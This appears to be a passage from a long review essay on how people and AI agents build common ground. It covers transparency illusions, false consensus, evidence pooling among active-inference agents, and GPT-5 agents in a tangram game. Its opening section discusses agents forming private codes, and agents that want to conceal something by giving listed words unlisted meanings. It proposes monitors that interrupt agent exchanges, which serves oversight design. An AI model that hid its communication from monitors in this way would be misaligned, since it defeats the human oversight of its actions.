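Agents don't necessarily develop such names. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* that pairs of GPT-5 agents kept describing tangrams at length and formed no partner-specific names. Their transcripts should therefore be easier to follow than those of human pairs. A private code is more likely among agents trained together with a penalty for long messages. A reader may also notice evasive answers that the receiving agent accepts, as the overhearers did in Bly's study.

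The human experiments suggest several ways to make agents easier to follow, but didn't test them on agents. One is to rotate the agents' partners. The communities that Garrod and Doherty studied converged on a single way of describing the maze, and the speakers in Hawkins and colleagues' experiment gave longer descriptions again when they met a new partner. Rotation would therefore give a reader fewer codes to learn and more explanations of them. It would also slow the agents down, as the mergers slowed the students, and outsiders might still not understand a code that everyone in a group shares.

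A required public vocabulary would help with anything that designers can list in advance. For new things, agents could add each name to a public glossary, with a definition, when they first use it. They would probably need to be instructed to do this, because even practised directors in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment never told a new partner what they would call a figure from then on. Requiring ordinary English would not be enough, because outsiders may not know what a phrase like "guy hunching" refers to, even though the words are ordinary. The glossary would also have to cover procedure, because Mills's students all typed "AAA", but some meant that they had just selected the word and others meant that they were about to. Agents that wanted to conceal something could still give a listed word an unlisted meaning.

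Letting outsiders interrupt is the best-supported remedy, because even newcomers made few mistakes in the tangram game once they could ask questions. A person or a monitoring model could stop the agents and ask what a name refers to, or say what it thinks they are about to do and let them correct it. Every interruption would delay the agents, so the monitor might interrupt only for a random sample of exchanges and for actions that would be hard to undo. It would also have to recognise its own misunderstandings, since an overhearer who is confident of the wrong figure has no reason to ask.

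## Do people know when they have been understood?

Being able to ask questions helps a listener only if he notices that he is lost, and a speaker will rephrase only if she doubts that he has followed her. Grounding therefore depends on how well each of them can judge whether he has understood. Two common errors affect this judgment.

Suppose a man tells a friend that a film was "fine", meaning that it disappointed him. He may overestimate how easily she can tell what he meant, which is the illusion of transparency. He may also overestimate how many others were disappointed, which is false consensus. He can make either error without the other. He might know that everyone else loved the film and still think his tone made his opinion obvious. Or he might realise he had been unclear and still assume she felt the same way.

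### Overestimating how clear one's meaning is

Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec found in *The illusion of transparency* (1998) that people who lie overestimate how often others will detect their lies. They suggest that people start from their own experience and adjust too little for the fact that others don't share it. A nervous liar knows that nobody else can feel her heart pounding, but she still thinks her nervousness shows more than it does.

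Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators overestimated how much their partners had learned about their preferences. This happened both when negotiators tried to conceal their preferences and when experienced negotiators tried to convey some of them.

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested whether speakers know when a listener has understood them. Each of 40 speakers read 16 ambiguous sentences to a listener, trying to convey one particular meaning of each. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man could have the gun. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reports that speakers thought listeners had understood 72 per cent of the sentences, but listeners had understood only 61 per cent.

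The average hides how often speakers missed a failure. They believed that listeners had understood 46 per cent of the sentences that listeners in fact got wrong, and they doubted only 12 per cent of those that listeners got right. (The Maroon and a university news article, Schonwald's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, both give the 46 per cent as a share of the sentences that speakers thought had succeeded. That doesn't fit the other figures, whereas 46 per cent of 39 plus 88 per cent of 61 comes to the reported 72.)

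One explanation is that a speaker who knows what she means can't easily imagine not knowing it. *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an experiment by Keysar and Bridget Bly. They taught some people the real meanings of obsolete idioms such as "the goose hangs high", and taught others the opposite meanings. Each group expected a person who had never heard the idiom to guess the meaning that group had learned.

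Knowing the intended meaning can't fully explain why speakers overestimate how often they are understood. Keysar and Henly played recordings of their speakers to 37 other people and told them the intended meanings. These overhearers thought that listeners had understood 56 per cent of the time, slightly below the true figure. Keysar suggests that speaking takes effort, which leaves less attention for judging the result, and that speakers give themselves credit for pauses and stresses that listeners barely notice. Van Boven and colleagues also ruled out knowledge alone as the explanation for their negotiators' errors.

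Email removes the pauses and stresses of speech, but writers don't seem to allow for this. Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues (2005) had people send each other serious and sarcastic statements, either by email or by voice. Senders expected their partners to recognise the tone nearly 80 per cent of the time in both cases. Partners did so about three-quarters of the time when they heard the sender's voice, but only a little over half the time by email, where guessing would have been right half the time. The recipients were even more overconfident than the senders, believing they had recognised the tone about 90 per cent of the time.

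Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether people still overestimate understanding when they have no common language. For comparison, they also tested 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers. One person in each pair said 12 ambiguous phrases aloud, and the other chose among four possible meanings for each. For example, "What have you been up to?" could express suspicion of an affair, suspicion of a surprise party, anger at someone's lateness or ordinary interest. Listeners in these pairs chose the right meaning 44 per cent of the time, but speakers estimated 70 per cent and listeners 85 per cent.

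The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. The Americans chose the correct meaning 35 per cent of the time but thought they had done so 65 per cent of the time. The Chinese speakers had predicted that they would be right 50 per cent of the time. Both groups had some reason to expect success, because the Americans had the phrases and the possible meanings in English and only had to judge the tone of voice. The Americans did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but both groups underestimated how much not knowing Chinese would matter.

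All of these experiments used material that was hard to interpret, which makes overestimation more likely. Someone who is right 44 per cent of the time and makes random errors in judging her own performance has more room to guess too high than too low. We therefore can't infer from them how large the illusion is in ordinary talk, where the situation usually rules out most possible meanings. Keysar reasonably makes the opposite point, that the illusion could be larger in everyday conversation because people there don't get the warning about ambiguity that his speakers had.

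### Friends, spouses and neighbouring languages

If difficulty alone explained why speakers overestimate how well they are understood, they should overestimate less with partners they find easier to understand. *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) compared friends and spouses with strangers, using ambiguous phrases like those Lau and colleagues later adapted. Four people sat in a circle facing outwards. One said ten phrases, and the other three guessed what each one meant. Speakers expected their friend or spouse to understand much more than the strangers would. Friends and spouses actually did only slightly better than strangers, and the difference could have been due to chance.

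The spouses had been married for 14 years on average, but their accuracy did not differ reliably from the strangers'. Speakers were still more confident with their spouses, rating their confidence at 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.0 for the strangers. Listeners gave almost the same ratings. With 24 couples, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for spouses, so its evidence that confidence rises more than accuracy is stronger than its evidence that marriage makes no difference to accuracy.

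Another of their experiments used Keysar's partly hidden shelves. Listeners looked at the object the speaker couldn't see about equally often whether the speaker was a friend or a stranger. But they moved the wrong object on 24 per cent of trials with a friend and 15 per cent with a stranger. Savitsky and colleagues conclude that people make less effort to correct their first interpretation when they assume that the other person thinks as they do.

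Familiar-sounding languages have a similar effect. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) had people listen to 12 sentences in Spanish or in a Chinese dialect from northern Jiangsu and choose the meaning of each from four options. None of the Italian or Mandarin-speaking listeners knew either language. Native Spanish speakers also did the task in Spanish. The last column shows by how many percentage points each group overestimated its accuracy, calculated before rounding.

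| Listeners | Language they heard | Thought they were right | Were right | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Spanish (close) | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Italian | Jiangsu dialect (distant) | 54% | 26% | 28 |
| Mandarin | Jiangsu dialect (close) | 83% | 30% | 53 |
| Mandarin | Spanish (distant) | 77% | 32% | 45 |
| Spanish | Spanish (native) | 89% | 42% | 48 |

The Italians overestimated their accuracy more in Spanish than in the Chinese dialect, even though they found Spanish easier, so difficulty alone does not explain the error. The Mandarin speakers wrongly thought they were more accurate with the dialect, which resembled their own language. The listeners could always read the sentences on screen in their own language, so the Italians learned nothing new about a sentence's meaning by recognising a Spanish word, but recognising it seems to have made them feel that they understood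 why the speaker was saying the sentence.

Ren and colleagues use a statistical analysis to argue that closeness raises confidence, which raises overestimation. But they measured confidence by asking listeners how sure they were of an answer, and overestimation by asking whether they thought it was right. These questions are nearly the same, so the analysis adds little to the comparison in the table.

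### Is one's own view evidence about other people?

Friends are often alike, so it is reasonable to expect a friend to think as you do. The same defence applies to false consensus, which Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House reported in 1977. In their best-known study, they asked students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of others would too, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent.

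The students who agreed to the request and those who refused were estimating the same thing, so at least one group must have been wrong. Ross and colleagues took the gap between their estimates as a sign of bias. Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that both groups could have been reasoning well. Each student's own response gave her one piece of evidence about how students respond to the request, so those who agreed had different evidence from those who refused.

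Suppose a student starts out thinking that the proportion who would agree is equally likely to be 25, 50 or 75 per cent. She then finds that she is willing to do it herself. If she is a typical student, her willingness was three times as likely under the highest proportion as under the lowest. Bayes' rule gives

P(25%) : P(50%) : P(75%) = 0.25 : 0.5 : 0.75,

or probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Her estimate of the proportion who would agree is now

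(1/6 × 25) + (1/3 × 50) + (1/2 × 75) ≈ 58 per cent.

A student who starts with the same beliefs but refuses should estimate 42 per cent. If both students start out thinking that every proportion from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, their estimates should be further apart, at 67 and 33 per cent. The real gap was 29 points, slightly smaller than this 34-point difference.

A gap between the groups doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. But real students know a good deal about other students, and the more they know, the less one extra response should matter. To show a bias, an experimenter has to know what other evidence people have and check whether they give their own response too much weight relative to it.

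In 1994, Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement asked people to estimate how many others would agree with statements from a personality inventory. In one experiment, people also learned how a randomly chosen stranger had responded. Their own answers affected their estimates more than the stranger's did, even though both were equally informative about what the population thinks. In another experiment, people saw the unanimous answers of 20 randomly chosen others and still gave too much weight to their own.

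Someone who knows whether 20 other people agree with a statement should give her own opinion little weight when estimating how many people agree with it. If she begins by treating every proportion as equally likely, and then sees k people out of n agree, she should estimate the proportion at (k + 1)/(n + 2). If all 20 of the others disagree, the estimate is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. If she herself agrees, counting her makes it one person out of 21 and raises the estimate by about four points, to 2/23, or 8.7 per cent.

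Dawes was right that people should use their own views as evidence, and that Ross and colleagues' result was not enough to show a bias. But Krueger and Clement's results show that people give their own views too much weight. A person might be justified in giving her own answer somewhat more weight than a stranger's, because she knows whether she read the question carefully and meant what she said, but that can't justify giving one answer much weight against 20.

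### Different concepts behind the same word

False consensus also affects the meanings of words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Louis Marti, Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge how similar various animals were to each other, and how similar various American politicians were. They also asked which features went with each word. By grouping people whose judgments were alike, they estimated that people hold at least ten to 30 measurably different concepts for even a common noun. People tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared their concepts.

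If ten versions of a concept were equally common, two strangers would have the same one 10 per cent of the time. With 30 equally common versions, they would match about 3 per cent of the time. Matches would be more frequent if some versions were more common than others. If half of all people had one version and the rest were spread evenly over nine others, two strangers would match about 28 per cent of the time.

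Many of these differences are harmless. Two people who disagree about whether penguins are heavy can still pick out the same photograph of a penguin, so they have understood each other well enough for that purpose. The difference might matter if one asked the other for a list of heavy birds, but until then they would have no reason to suspect it, since people with any of the ten concepts would all say "penguin". Using the same word doesn't show that they share a concept, just as using "C 3" didn't show that people numbered the maze in the same way.

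### Does feedback cure the error?

Lau and colleagues' listeners couldn't ask questions, and the speakers couldn't see their faces. In conversation, people can do both, and this often helps them understand each other. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs got only 2 per cent of the tangrams wrong. But in that game, a matcher who couldn't match a description to a figure usually knew it. Feedback is less useful when the listener is satisfied with a wrong interpretation.

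We can use Lau and colleagues' results to estimate how much it would help if listeners reported whether they had understood. When the Chinese listeners thought they had chosen the right meaning, they were wrong 54 per cent of the time. If they had said "got it" each time they thought so, this should have raised a speaker's estimate of success only from 44 to 46 per cent. Speaker and listener both believed they had succeeded on 61 per cent of phrases, and they were right about only 52 per cent of these.

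A listener who said which of the four meanings he had chosen would have revealed the error at once. This supports Clark and Brennan's view that a relevant reply is stronger evidence of understanding than "uh huh". It also points to a weakness in Pickering and Garrod's later theory, in which people signal whether they think they are aligned, because such signals cannot be more accurate than the listener's own judgment.

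Even a specific reply can mislead. Lau and colleagues describe a man named Y. Bassok who was booking a ticket through a travel agent. The agent asked for his first initial and last name, and he said "Y". She heard "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He saw the mistake, told her that Y was his initial, and spelled his surname. She apparently took the last two letters to mean "OK", because the ticket she sent was in the name of Y. Bass. Neither of them noticed this second misunderstanding, which he caused while correcting the first.

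This can also happen when the stakes are high. Lau and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Chang and others in which doctors handed over patients at the end of a shift. For 60 per cent of patients, the incoming doctor did not identify the piece of information the outgoing doctor considered most important. Both doctors still rated the quality of the handover as high.

Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, tested whether people notice when a live conversation stops making sense. Each pair of strangers chatted by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people, while another pair discussed a different cartoon. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the program switched everyone to a partner from the other conversation, with no sign of the change on screen. People could then receive remarks about celebrities who weren't in their cartoon.

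Afterwards, the researchers explained that half of all participants had received some messages meant for somebody else, and offered people $3 for correctly guessing whether they were in that half. In the first study, where pairs looked for colour differences between their copies of the cartoon, eight of 19 people said no. In the second, where pairs discussed which of the celebrities they would like to spend a day with, five of 15 said no. These counts exclude six people whose answers contradicted each other. If we also exclude conversations in which the switches were hard to spot, eight of the remaining 26 people still said no.

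Some of those who said yes were probably guessing. Galantucci and Roberts also tested 20 people whose conversations were never switched, and six of them said that theirs had been. Among all 40 people in the switched conversations, including those with contradictory answers, 26 said yes. If 30 per cent of those who noticed nothing said yes anyway, then only about half of the 40 noticed the switch. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The chat also had little at stake, and some people may have found a remark odd but not worth mentioning to a stranger.

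Four judges who read the transcripts did much better. They recognised 19 of the 20 switched transcripts from the first study and 16 of the 20 from the second, but they knew what to look for and did not have to keep up a conversation. Galantucci and Roberts suggest that people in a conversation assume each remark is relevant and look for an interpretation that makes it so. This usually helps them understand each other, but it can also lead them to explain away evidence that something has gone wrong.

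Telling people the facts doesn't eliminate false consensus either. Krueger and Clement taught one group of participants about the bias, gave another feedback on how many people agreed with each statement, and gave a third both. All three groups still showed the bias. Feedback seems to correct particular misunderstandings much better than it corrects the general tendency to expect others to understand and agree.

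### Predicting the errors of an artificial agent

An agent that uses its own model to predict how a partner will interpret a message can make two errors. It will consider a message clear if it would be clear to itself, and it will treat its own concepts as the usual ones. The prior belief that others are aligned with oneself, proposed by Vasil and colleagues, would make these errors worse if the agent gave it too much weight. How the errors vary from partner to partner should depend on how the agent decides who resembles it.

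Suppose a partner acts correctly on 95 per cent of messages when it shares the agent's concept and 40 per cent when it doesn't. If the agent assumes that every partner shares all its concepts, it will always expect 95 per cent. With a partner that shares 60 per cent of its concepts, the real figure is 73 per cent (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 40), so the agent overestimates by 22 points. With a partner that shares 20 per cent, the real figure is 51 per cent and the agent overestimates by 44 points. The agent is most overconfident about the partners that are least like it, which is the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found in people.

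An agent that judges similarity from vocabulary and style should behave more like the Italians. If the second partner writes in an unfamiliar format, the agent might correctly expect about 51 per cent from that partner, but still expect 95 per cent from the first because the first uses the same terms as the agent. It would then be most overconfident about partners that sound like it but learned their concepts from different data.

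Researchers could tell the two kinds of agent apart by pairing them with partners whose vocabulary and concepts vary independently. Before each partner acted, the agent would estimate the chance that the partner had understood, and the researchers would compare these estimates with what the partners did. Letting partners reply "understood" should improve the estimates only a little if they judge their own understanding as badly as people do. Having partners say what they are about to do should help much more, provided that the agent checks their answers against what it meant.

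## Should agents share conclusions, evidence or neither?

Partners who understand each other perfectly still have to decide what to tell each other. A person can report what she concluded and how sure she is, pass on the evidence behind her conclusion, or say nothing and let her partner learn from what she does.

### What people pool when they disagree

Bahrami and colleagues used a perceptual task in which two people who disagreed about which display held the odd patch had to settle on one answer. The researchers calculated how sensitive a pair could be under four assumptions about what the partners shared. Partners who share only their choices can toss a coin whenever they disagree, or learn from feedback which of them is more accurate and always follow that person. Neither method can make the pair more accurate than its better member.

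To do better than that, the partners have to share something about what they saw. Suppose the real difference in contrast between the two displays is d. A person perceives a difference x, which is d plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Her sensitivity, s, is 1/σ, so smaller errors mean higher sensitivity.

If the partners share only their confidence, each in effect reports x/σ. They add the two reports, and the sign of the total tells them which display to choose. The total is d(s₁ + s₂) on average. Each report has an error of size 1, and two independent errors of size 1 combine to √2, so the pair's sensitivity is

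(s₁ + s₂) / √2.

If they share the evidence itself, each reports x and σ separately. They can then weight each x by 1/σ², which gives the most accurate combination, and their sensitivity is

√(s₁² + s₂²).

| Partners' sensitivities | Better partner alone | Sharing confidence | Sharing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 2 | 1.77 | 2.06 |

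Sharing evidence always helps at least a little, but sharing confidence helps only if (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is greater than the stronger partner's sensitivity. For that, the weaker partner's sensitivity must be more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, times the stronger partner's. In the last row it is only 0.25 times, so the stronger partner would do better alone than by sharing confidence.

Confidence can mislead because it combines the strength of a signal with its reliability. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, illustrate this with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed a line. Suppose one umpire saw the foot 1 cm over the line, and her errors are typically about 1 cm. The other saw it 5 cm behind the line, but his errors are typically about 4 cm. Confidence here is the distance divided by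 the typical error, which is 1 for her and 1.25 for him, so they go with him. If they had shared the distances and errors, they would have weighted her 1 cm by 1 and his 5 cm by 1/16, and gone with her.

Real pairs behaved as if they shared confidence. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities did better than their better members, but both formulas predicted that. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display, which made the formulas' predictions differ. Pairs with very different sensitivities did about as well as the confidence formula predicted and worse than the evidence formula predicted. When the weaker partner had less than 0.4 times the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the stronger partner alone. Bahrami and colleagues never heard a pair discuss contrast and reliability separately, but they can't rule out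 that people shared their evidence and combined it badly.

Talking helped pairs more than being told the right answers. When partners could exchange only their choices, the pair did no better than its better member, even though the experimenters told them the answers. Pairs who could talk still outperformed their better member when nobody told them the answers.

### Treating partners as equals

A badly matched pair could avoid the loss by giving the better partner more say. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, tested whether people do this. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), 98 men in Denmark, Iran and China did a similar task in pairs, 256 times per pair. When partners disagreed, the program randomly picked one to make the final decision.

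The better partner was right in about 70 per cent of disagreements. But when he had the final say, he chose his partner's answer more than 40 per cent of the time, and the weaker partner chose the better one's answer only about half the time. Both gave the weaker partner too much weight. They still did this when the researchers showed them how well each was performing, widened the gap by making the weaker partner's task harder, or paid them for correct decisions. People may do this to share responsibility for mistakes or, as *Making better decisions in groups* suggests, to avoid conflict.

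If the better partner is right in 70 per cent of disagreements but can't tell which ones, he should never give way. Giving way at random in 30 per cent of them would make him right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Medical Xpress calls 30 per cent the logical rate for him to give way, which would be correct if he could tell when the other partner was right.

A partner's stated confidence should help a listener judge an answer, but people also match their confidence to their partner's. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Dan Bang and others in which a computer showed partners each other's answers and confidence ratings, then adopted the more confident answer. The partners' ratings were closer together than those of people working alone.

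Matching confidence makes sense for partners of equal ability. If one uses confidence ratings from 4 to 6 and the other from 1 to 3, the first will decide every time. Once they use the same range, whoever is surer on a given trial decides. But if one partner is much better than the other, matching hides the difference. Bang and his colleagues found that pairs of unequal ability gained less from matching.

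Blanchard and colleagues had 105 pairs answer general knowledge questions. Partners' confidence became more similar both when they discussed a question and when they only saw each other's answers and confidence ratings on a screen. Pairs with more similar confidence tended to gain more accuracy, but only when they couldn't talk. People who talk can also ask for reasons, and the pairs who did so were the most accurate overall. Agents that exchange only an answer and a confidence rating are like the pairs who couldn't talk, so a common confidence scale should matter more for them than for agents that can ask for reasons.

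### Counting the same evidence twice

The formulas for pairs assume that the partners' reports are independent, but people who can see each other's choices may copy them. *Mirroring and beyond* (Hasson and Frith, 2016) describes information cascades, in which people choose in turn and can see what earlier people chose.

Suppose four investors are choosing between stocks A and B, and each has private evidence that favours one of them by 2 to 1. The first two follow their evidence and buy B. The third investor's evidence favours A, but the earlier choices favour B by 4 to 1, so she buys B too. She would have bought it whatever her own evidence was, so the fourth investor can learn nothing from her choice. If he counts it as evidence anyway, he will think the three choices favour B by 8 to 1 when they favour it by only 4 to 1.

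Two artificial agents can become overconfident from a single observation if they treat each other's reports as new evidence. Suppose agent 1 has evidence that favours a hypothesis by 4 to 1 and sends this to agent 2, which has no opinion. Agent 2 now also has odds of 4 to 1. It reports its belief to agent 1, which multiplies the two odds and reaches 16 to 1. Agent 1 reports that, and agent 2 multiplies its own 4 by 16 to reach 64 to 1. Agent 2's confidence has risen from 80 per cent to more than 98 per cent.

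Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, showed how this affects active inference agents. Their agents search for an object on a network of connected locations. At each step an agent moves and checks for the object with a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time. It also receives the other agents' current beliefs about the object's location and treats them as observations, as Friston and colleagues' lookouts did.

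In an echo chamber, one of two failures the researchers describe, agents become surer without new evidence. Two agents started with a slight belief that the object was at one of two locations, and the researchers restricted their movements so they could learn nothing more about it. The agents still became more confident with each exchange.

In the other failure, self-doubt, agents disregard what they see. Four agents started out almost certain that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually went there and found nothing, but they still believed the object was there.

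For example, suppose four agents each start with odds of 9 to 1 that the object is at location 1. One goes there and sees nothing, which is four times as likely if the object is somewhere else, so that agent's odds should fall to 9 to 4. But the other three each report 9 to 1, and multiplying by their reports raises its odds to about 1,640 to 1.

### Sending only what is new

As a remedy, Çatal and colleagues propose that agents send likelihoods, meaning how probable their latest observation is for each place the object could be. Each agent leaves out its prior beliefs, so the others receive only the evidence from its observation. In the example, if all four agents looked at location 1 once and saw nothing, the odds that the object is there would fall to 9/256, or a probability of about 3 per cent. When the researchers reran both simulations with likelihoods, neither failure occurred.

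However, agents that sent likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that sent beliefs, and both did better than agents that did not communicate. These trials covered every combination of starting positions and object locations, whereas the researchers had set up the echo chamber and self-doubt simulations to produce those failures. The results therefore show that sending likelihoods prevents a serious error, but not that the error is common enough to affect average performance in a simple search.

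If agents send only their latest likelihoods, one that misses a message loses that evidence for good. Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, have robots send everything they have learned since they last pooled their beliefs. If n robots start from a shared belief q₀ and end with beliefs q₁ to qₙ, the correct combined belief is

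q ∝ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) / q₀ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose three robots share odds of 4 to 1, and each then finds independent evidence of 2 to 1. Each now has odds of 8 to 1. Multiplying these gives 512 to 1, which counts the shared belief three times. Dividing by 4² removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds, 32 to 1. It is simpler for each robot to send only its new 2 to 1, and for the others to multiply their odds by it. If a message is lost, the team has less evidence, but the rest is still counted correctly.

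Agents that don't know where each other's beliefs came from can average them. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026), simulated agents do this by raising each belief to a power, with the powers adding up to one, and multiplying the results. If two agents both have odds of 4 to 1 and weight both beliefs equally, they stay at √4 × √4 = 4, however often they exchange beliefs. Repetition alone therefore can't make them more confident, but if each had separate evidence of 4 to 1, they should have reached 16 to 1.

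Language-model agents often send their evidence, reasoning and answer together. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) proposes a router that sends each agent only the evidence it lacks. This reduces repetition, but *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) points out that models can share an error before they exchange any messages. If two copies of a model are each right 80 per cent of the time and always make the same mistakes, the odds that an answer they agree on is right are 4 to 1, not the 16 to 1 they would be if the errors were independent. A router that looks for repeated evidence could miss the shared error, because each copy reached the wrong answer on its own.

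### Sharing plans as well as evidence

Robots that pool their evidence correctly may still waste effort, because robots with the same beliefs tend to pick the same place as the most informative to explore. Suppose two robots can each learn 1 bit by inspecting a rock that might be valuable. If both inspect it, each expects to gain 1 bit, but the team gains only 1 bit in total.

Wu and colleagues prove that no method of combining evidence afterwards can recover the loss. Instead, they have the robots choose plans in turn. Once a robot commits to a plan, it tells the others what evidence it expects to collect. The second robot can then see that it would learn nothing more from the rock and go somewhere else. If the calculations are exact, this procedure guarantees at least half of the maximum information the team could have gained. In simulations of three tasks, it achieved most of the value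 that a single planner controlling every robot would achieve.

This is a clear case of complementarity, because the robots benefit from having the same beliefs only if they use them to do different things.

### Sending neither

Agents can pool what they perceive without sending beliefs or evidence. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (2026) describes a naming game in which two agents attend to the same object and exchange only a name for it. The speaker proposes a name, and the listener decides whether to adopt it by comparing how well the old and new names fit its own perception.

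Suppose two names, X and Y, are equally common to begin with. The speaker's perception favours X by 4 to 1, so it proposes X 80 per cent of the time. The listener's perception favours Y by 2 to 1, so it always accepts a change to Y but accepts a change to X only half the time. When the listener is using Y, it switches to X with probability 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5). When it is using X, it switches to Y with probability 0.2. In the long run it uses X twice as often as Y, which is the same ratio the two agents would have got by combining their evidence directly (4 × 1/2). But this takes many exchanges, and neither agent can tell from a single name how sure the other is.

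Actions can also carry information. *Interactive inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulated two agents that have to press the same button in a maze, either red or blue. Each sees where the other is and infers which button it is heading for. An agent can reach either button in three moves through the central corridor, but the first two moves are the same for both buttons, so its partner learns little until the last one. The route around the edge takes five moves, but the first turn shows which button the agent has chosen. When only one agent knew the right button, it took the longer route to inform its partner.

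In another simulation, neither agent had a strong preference, and they settled on a button by watching each other. An agent that starts to favour red may become surer of red when its partner follows, although the partner knew nothing more than it did. This is harmless when either button will do, because red becomes the right choice once both agents expect it, as in Lewis's coordination problems. In Çatal and colleagues' search task, however, the object's location doesn't depend on what the agents agree on, so the same process could make them surer of a wrong location.

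Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, object that Maisto and colleagues' model requires agents to share a goal and reveal it through their movements. In Pitliya and colleagues' model, an agent keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about what its partner believes. Before acting, it works out what the partner is likely to do and how each of its own actions would fit. It also considers what the partner would learn, and adds only the change in the partner's beliefs to its own, so it doesn't count their shared beliefs twice.

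The researchers tested this on a three-by-three grid. Two ordinary agents that had to swap corners both headed through the centre, collided and got stuck. When one had the new model, it expected its partner to take the centre and went around. In a second task, both agents knew about the same apple. Two ordinary agents both went for it and only one ate, but an agent with the new model looked elsewhere and found another.

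Only one agent in each pair had the new model, so these tests don't show what happens when both agents try to anticipate each other. The planning also takes a lot of computation. With nine actions each, two agents have 81 joint actions per step and 531,441 joint plans over three steps, although the program saves time by ignoring unlikely ones.

### What the agents must already share

Every method depends on something that the agents have in common before they start.

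| What an agent gives its partner | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|
| An answer and its confidence | The same confidence scale, and similar ability or a way to tell who is better |
| Its whole belief | The same list of possible states, and a record of what they have already counted |
| Likelihoods (Çatal and colleagues) | The same list of possible states, honest partners and independent observations |
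| New evidence since the last exchange (Wu and colleagues) | The same starting belief and the same kind of model of the environment, but not the same sensors |
| A name | Attention to the same object, and the same set of names |
| Its movements (Maisto and colleagues) | A common goal, and the same understanding of which movements suit which goal |
| Nothing deliberate (Pitliya and colleagues) | No shared model, but the observer needs a good model of its partner's goals and beliefs |

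Agents that divide the world into the same states do best to share new evidence, sent as a likelihood for each state. If their states differ, those likelihoods are as ambiguous as "row" was to the maze players. Agents from different developers might therefore do better to send the original observation, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and let the receiver interpret it. Each item should also be labelled with its source, because when an agent forwards someone else's evidence as its own, other agents can count the same evidence more than once.

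The receiver still has to judge how reliable the sender is. An agent that thinks its sensor is right 80 per cent of the time will report evidence of 4 to 1. If the sensor is right only 60 per cent of the time, the report should have been 1.5 to 1. Çatal and colleagues' agents all had equally good sensors, so they could safely give each other's reports full weight. A useful next test would be to make one agent's sensor worse without telling any of them, as Bahrami and colleagues did with their displays, and see whether the others can learn from that agent's record to discount its reports.

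## Do AI agents build common ground with one another?

Agents built on language models usually send each other text, as people do when they chat online, whereas Friston and colleagues' lookouts broadcast explicit probability distributions. Experiments on language-model agents therefore test the theories of dialogue more directly than they test active inference. A language-model agent can also reread the whole conversation before each reply, unless the conversation is too long for the model to take in at once. If remembering a partner's words were enough to form conceptual pacts, these agents should form them easily.

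### GPT-5 agents playing the tangram game

Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people who had played a tangram game aloud. Both players see a board of 20 coloured pieces, one of which is marked on the informant's screen. The informant describes it, and the guesser can ask questions before choosing. A correct choice earns a point and the players swap roles, while a wrong one loses two points and they try again. The agents couldn't click on a piece, so the researchers gave each piece a two-letter label for the guesser to report to the program. The agents were not supposed to mention the labels to each other, and a session ended as soon as one did.

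| | People | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns per successful round, first 20 rounds | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Turns per successful round, whole session | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Informant's words, first time a piece came up | 29 | 72 |
| Informant's words, second time | 15 | 69 |
| Content words per round late in the session, compared with the start | about 30% | about 90% |

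People nearly halved the length of their descriptions the second time a piece came up, and eventually used names like "the batman". The agents kept writing phrases like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". These descriptions worked well enough that guessers rarely needed to ask questions.

The agents' lower success rate may be a poor measure of how well they understood each other. They failed in 45 of 905 rounds, or one round per pair, and every session ended because an agent mentioned a label. The failures therefore seem to be the rounds in which an agent broke the rule by doing so. If a failure ends the session, it will always come in the last round, however well the agents understand each other. This could explain why success fell as sessions went on, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that agents made poor use of their shared history. However,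 failed rounds tended to be long, so agents may have been more likely to break the rule when a piece was hard to describe.

### The shared-history control

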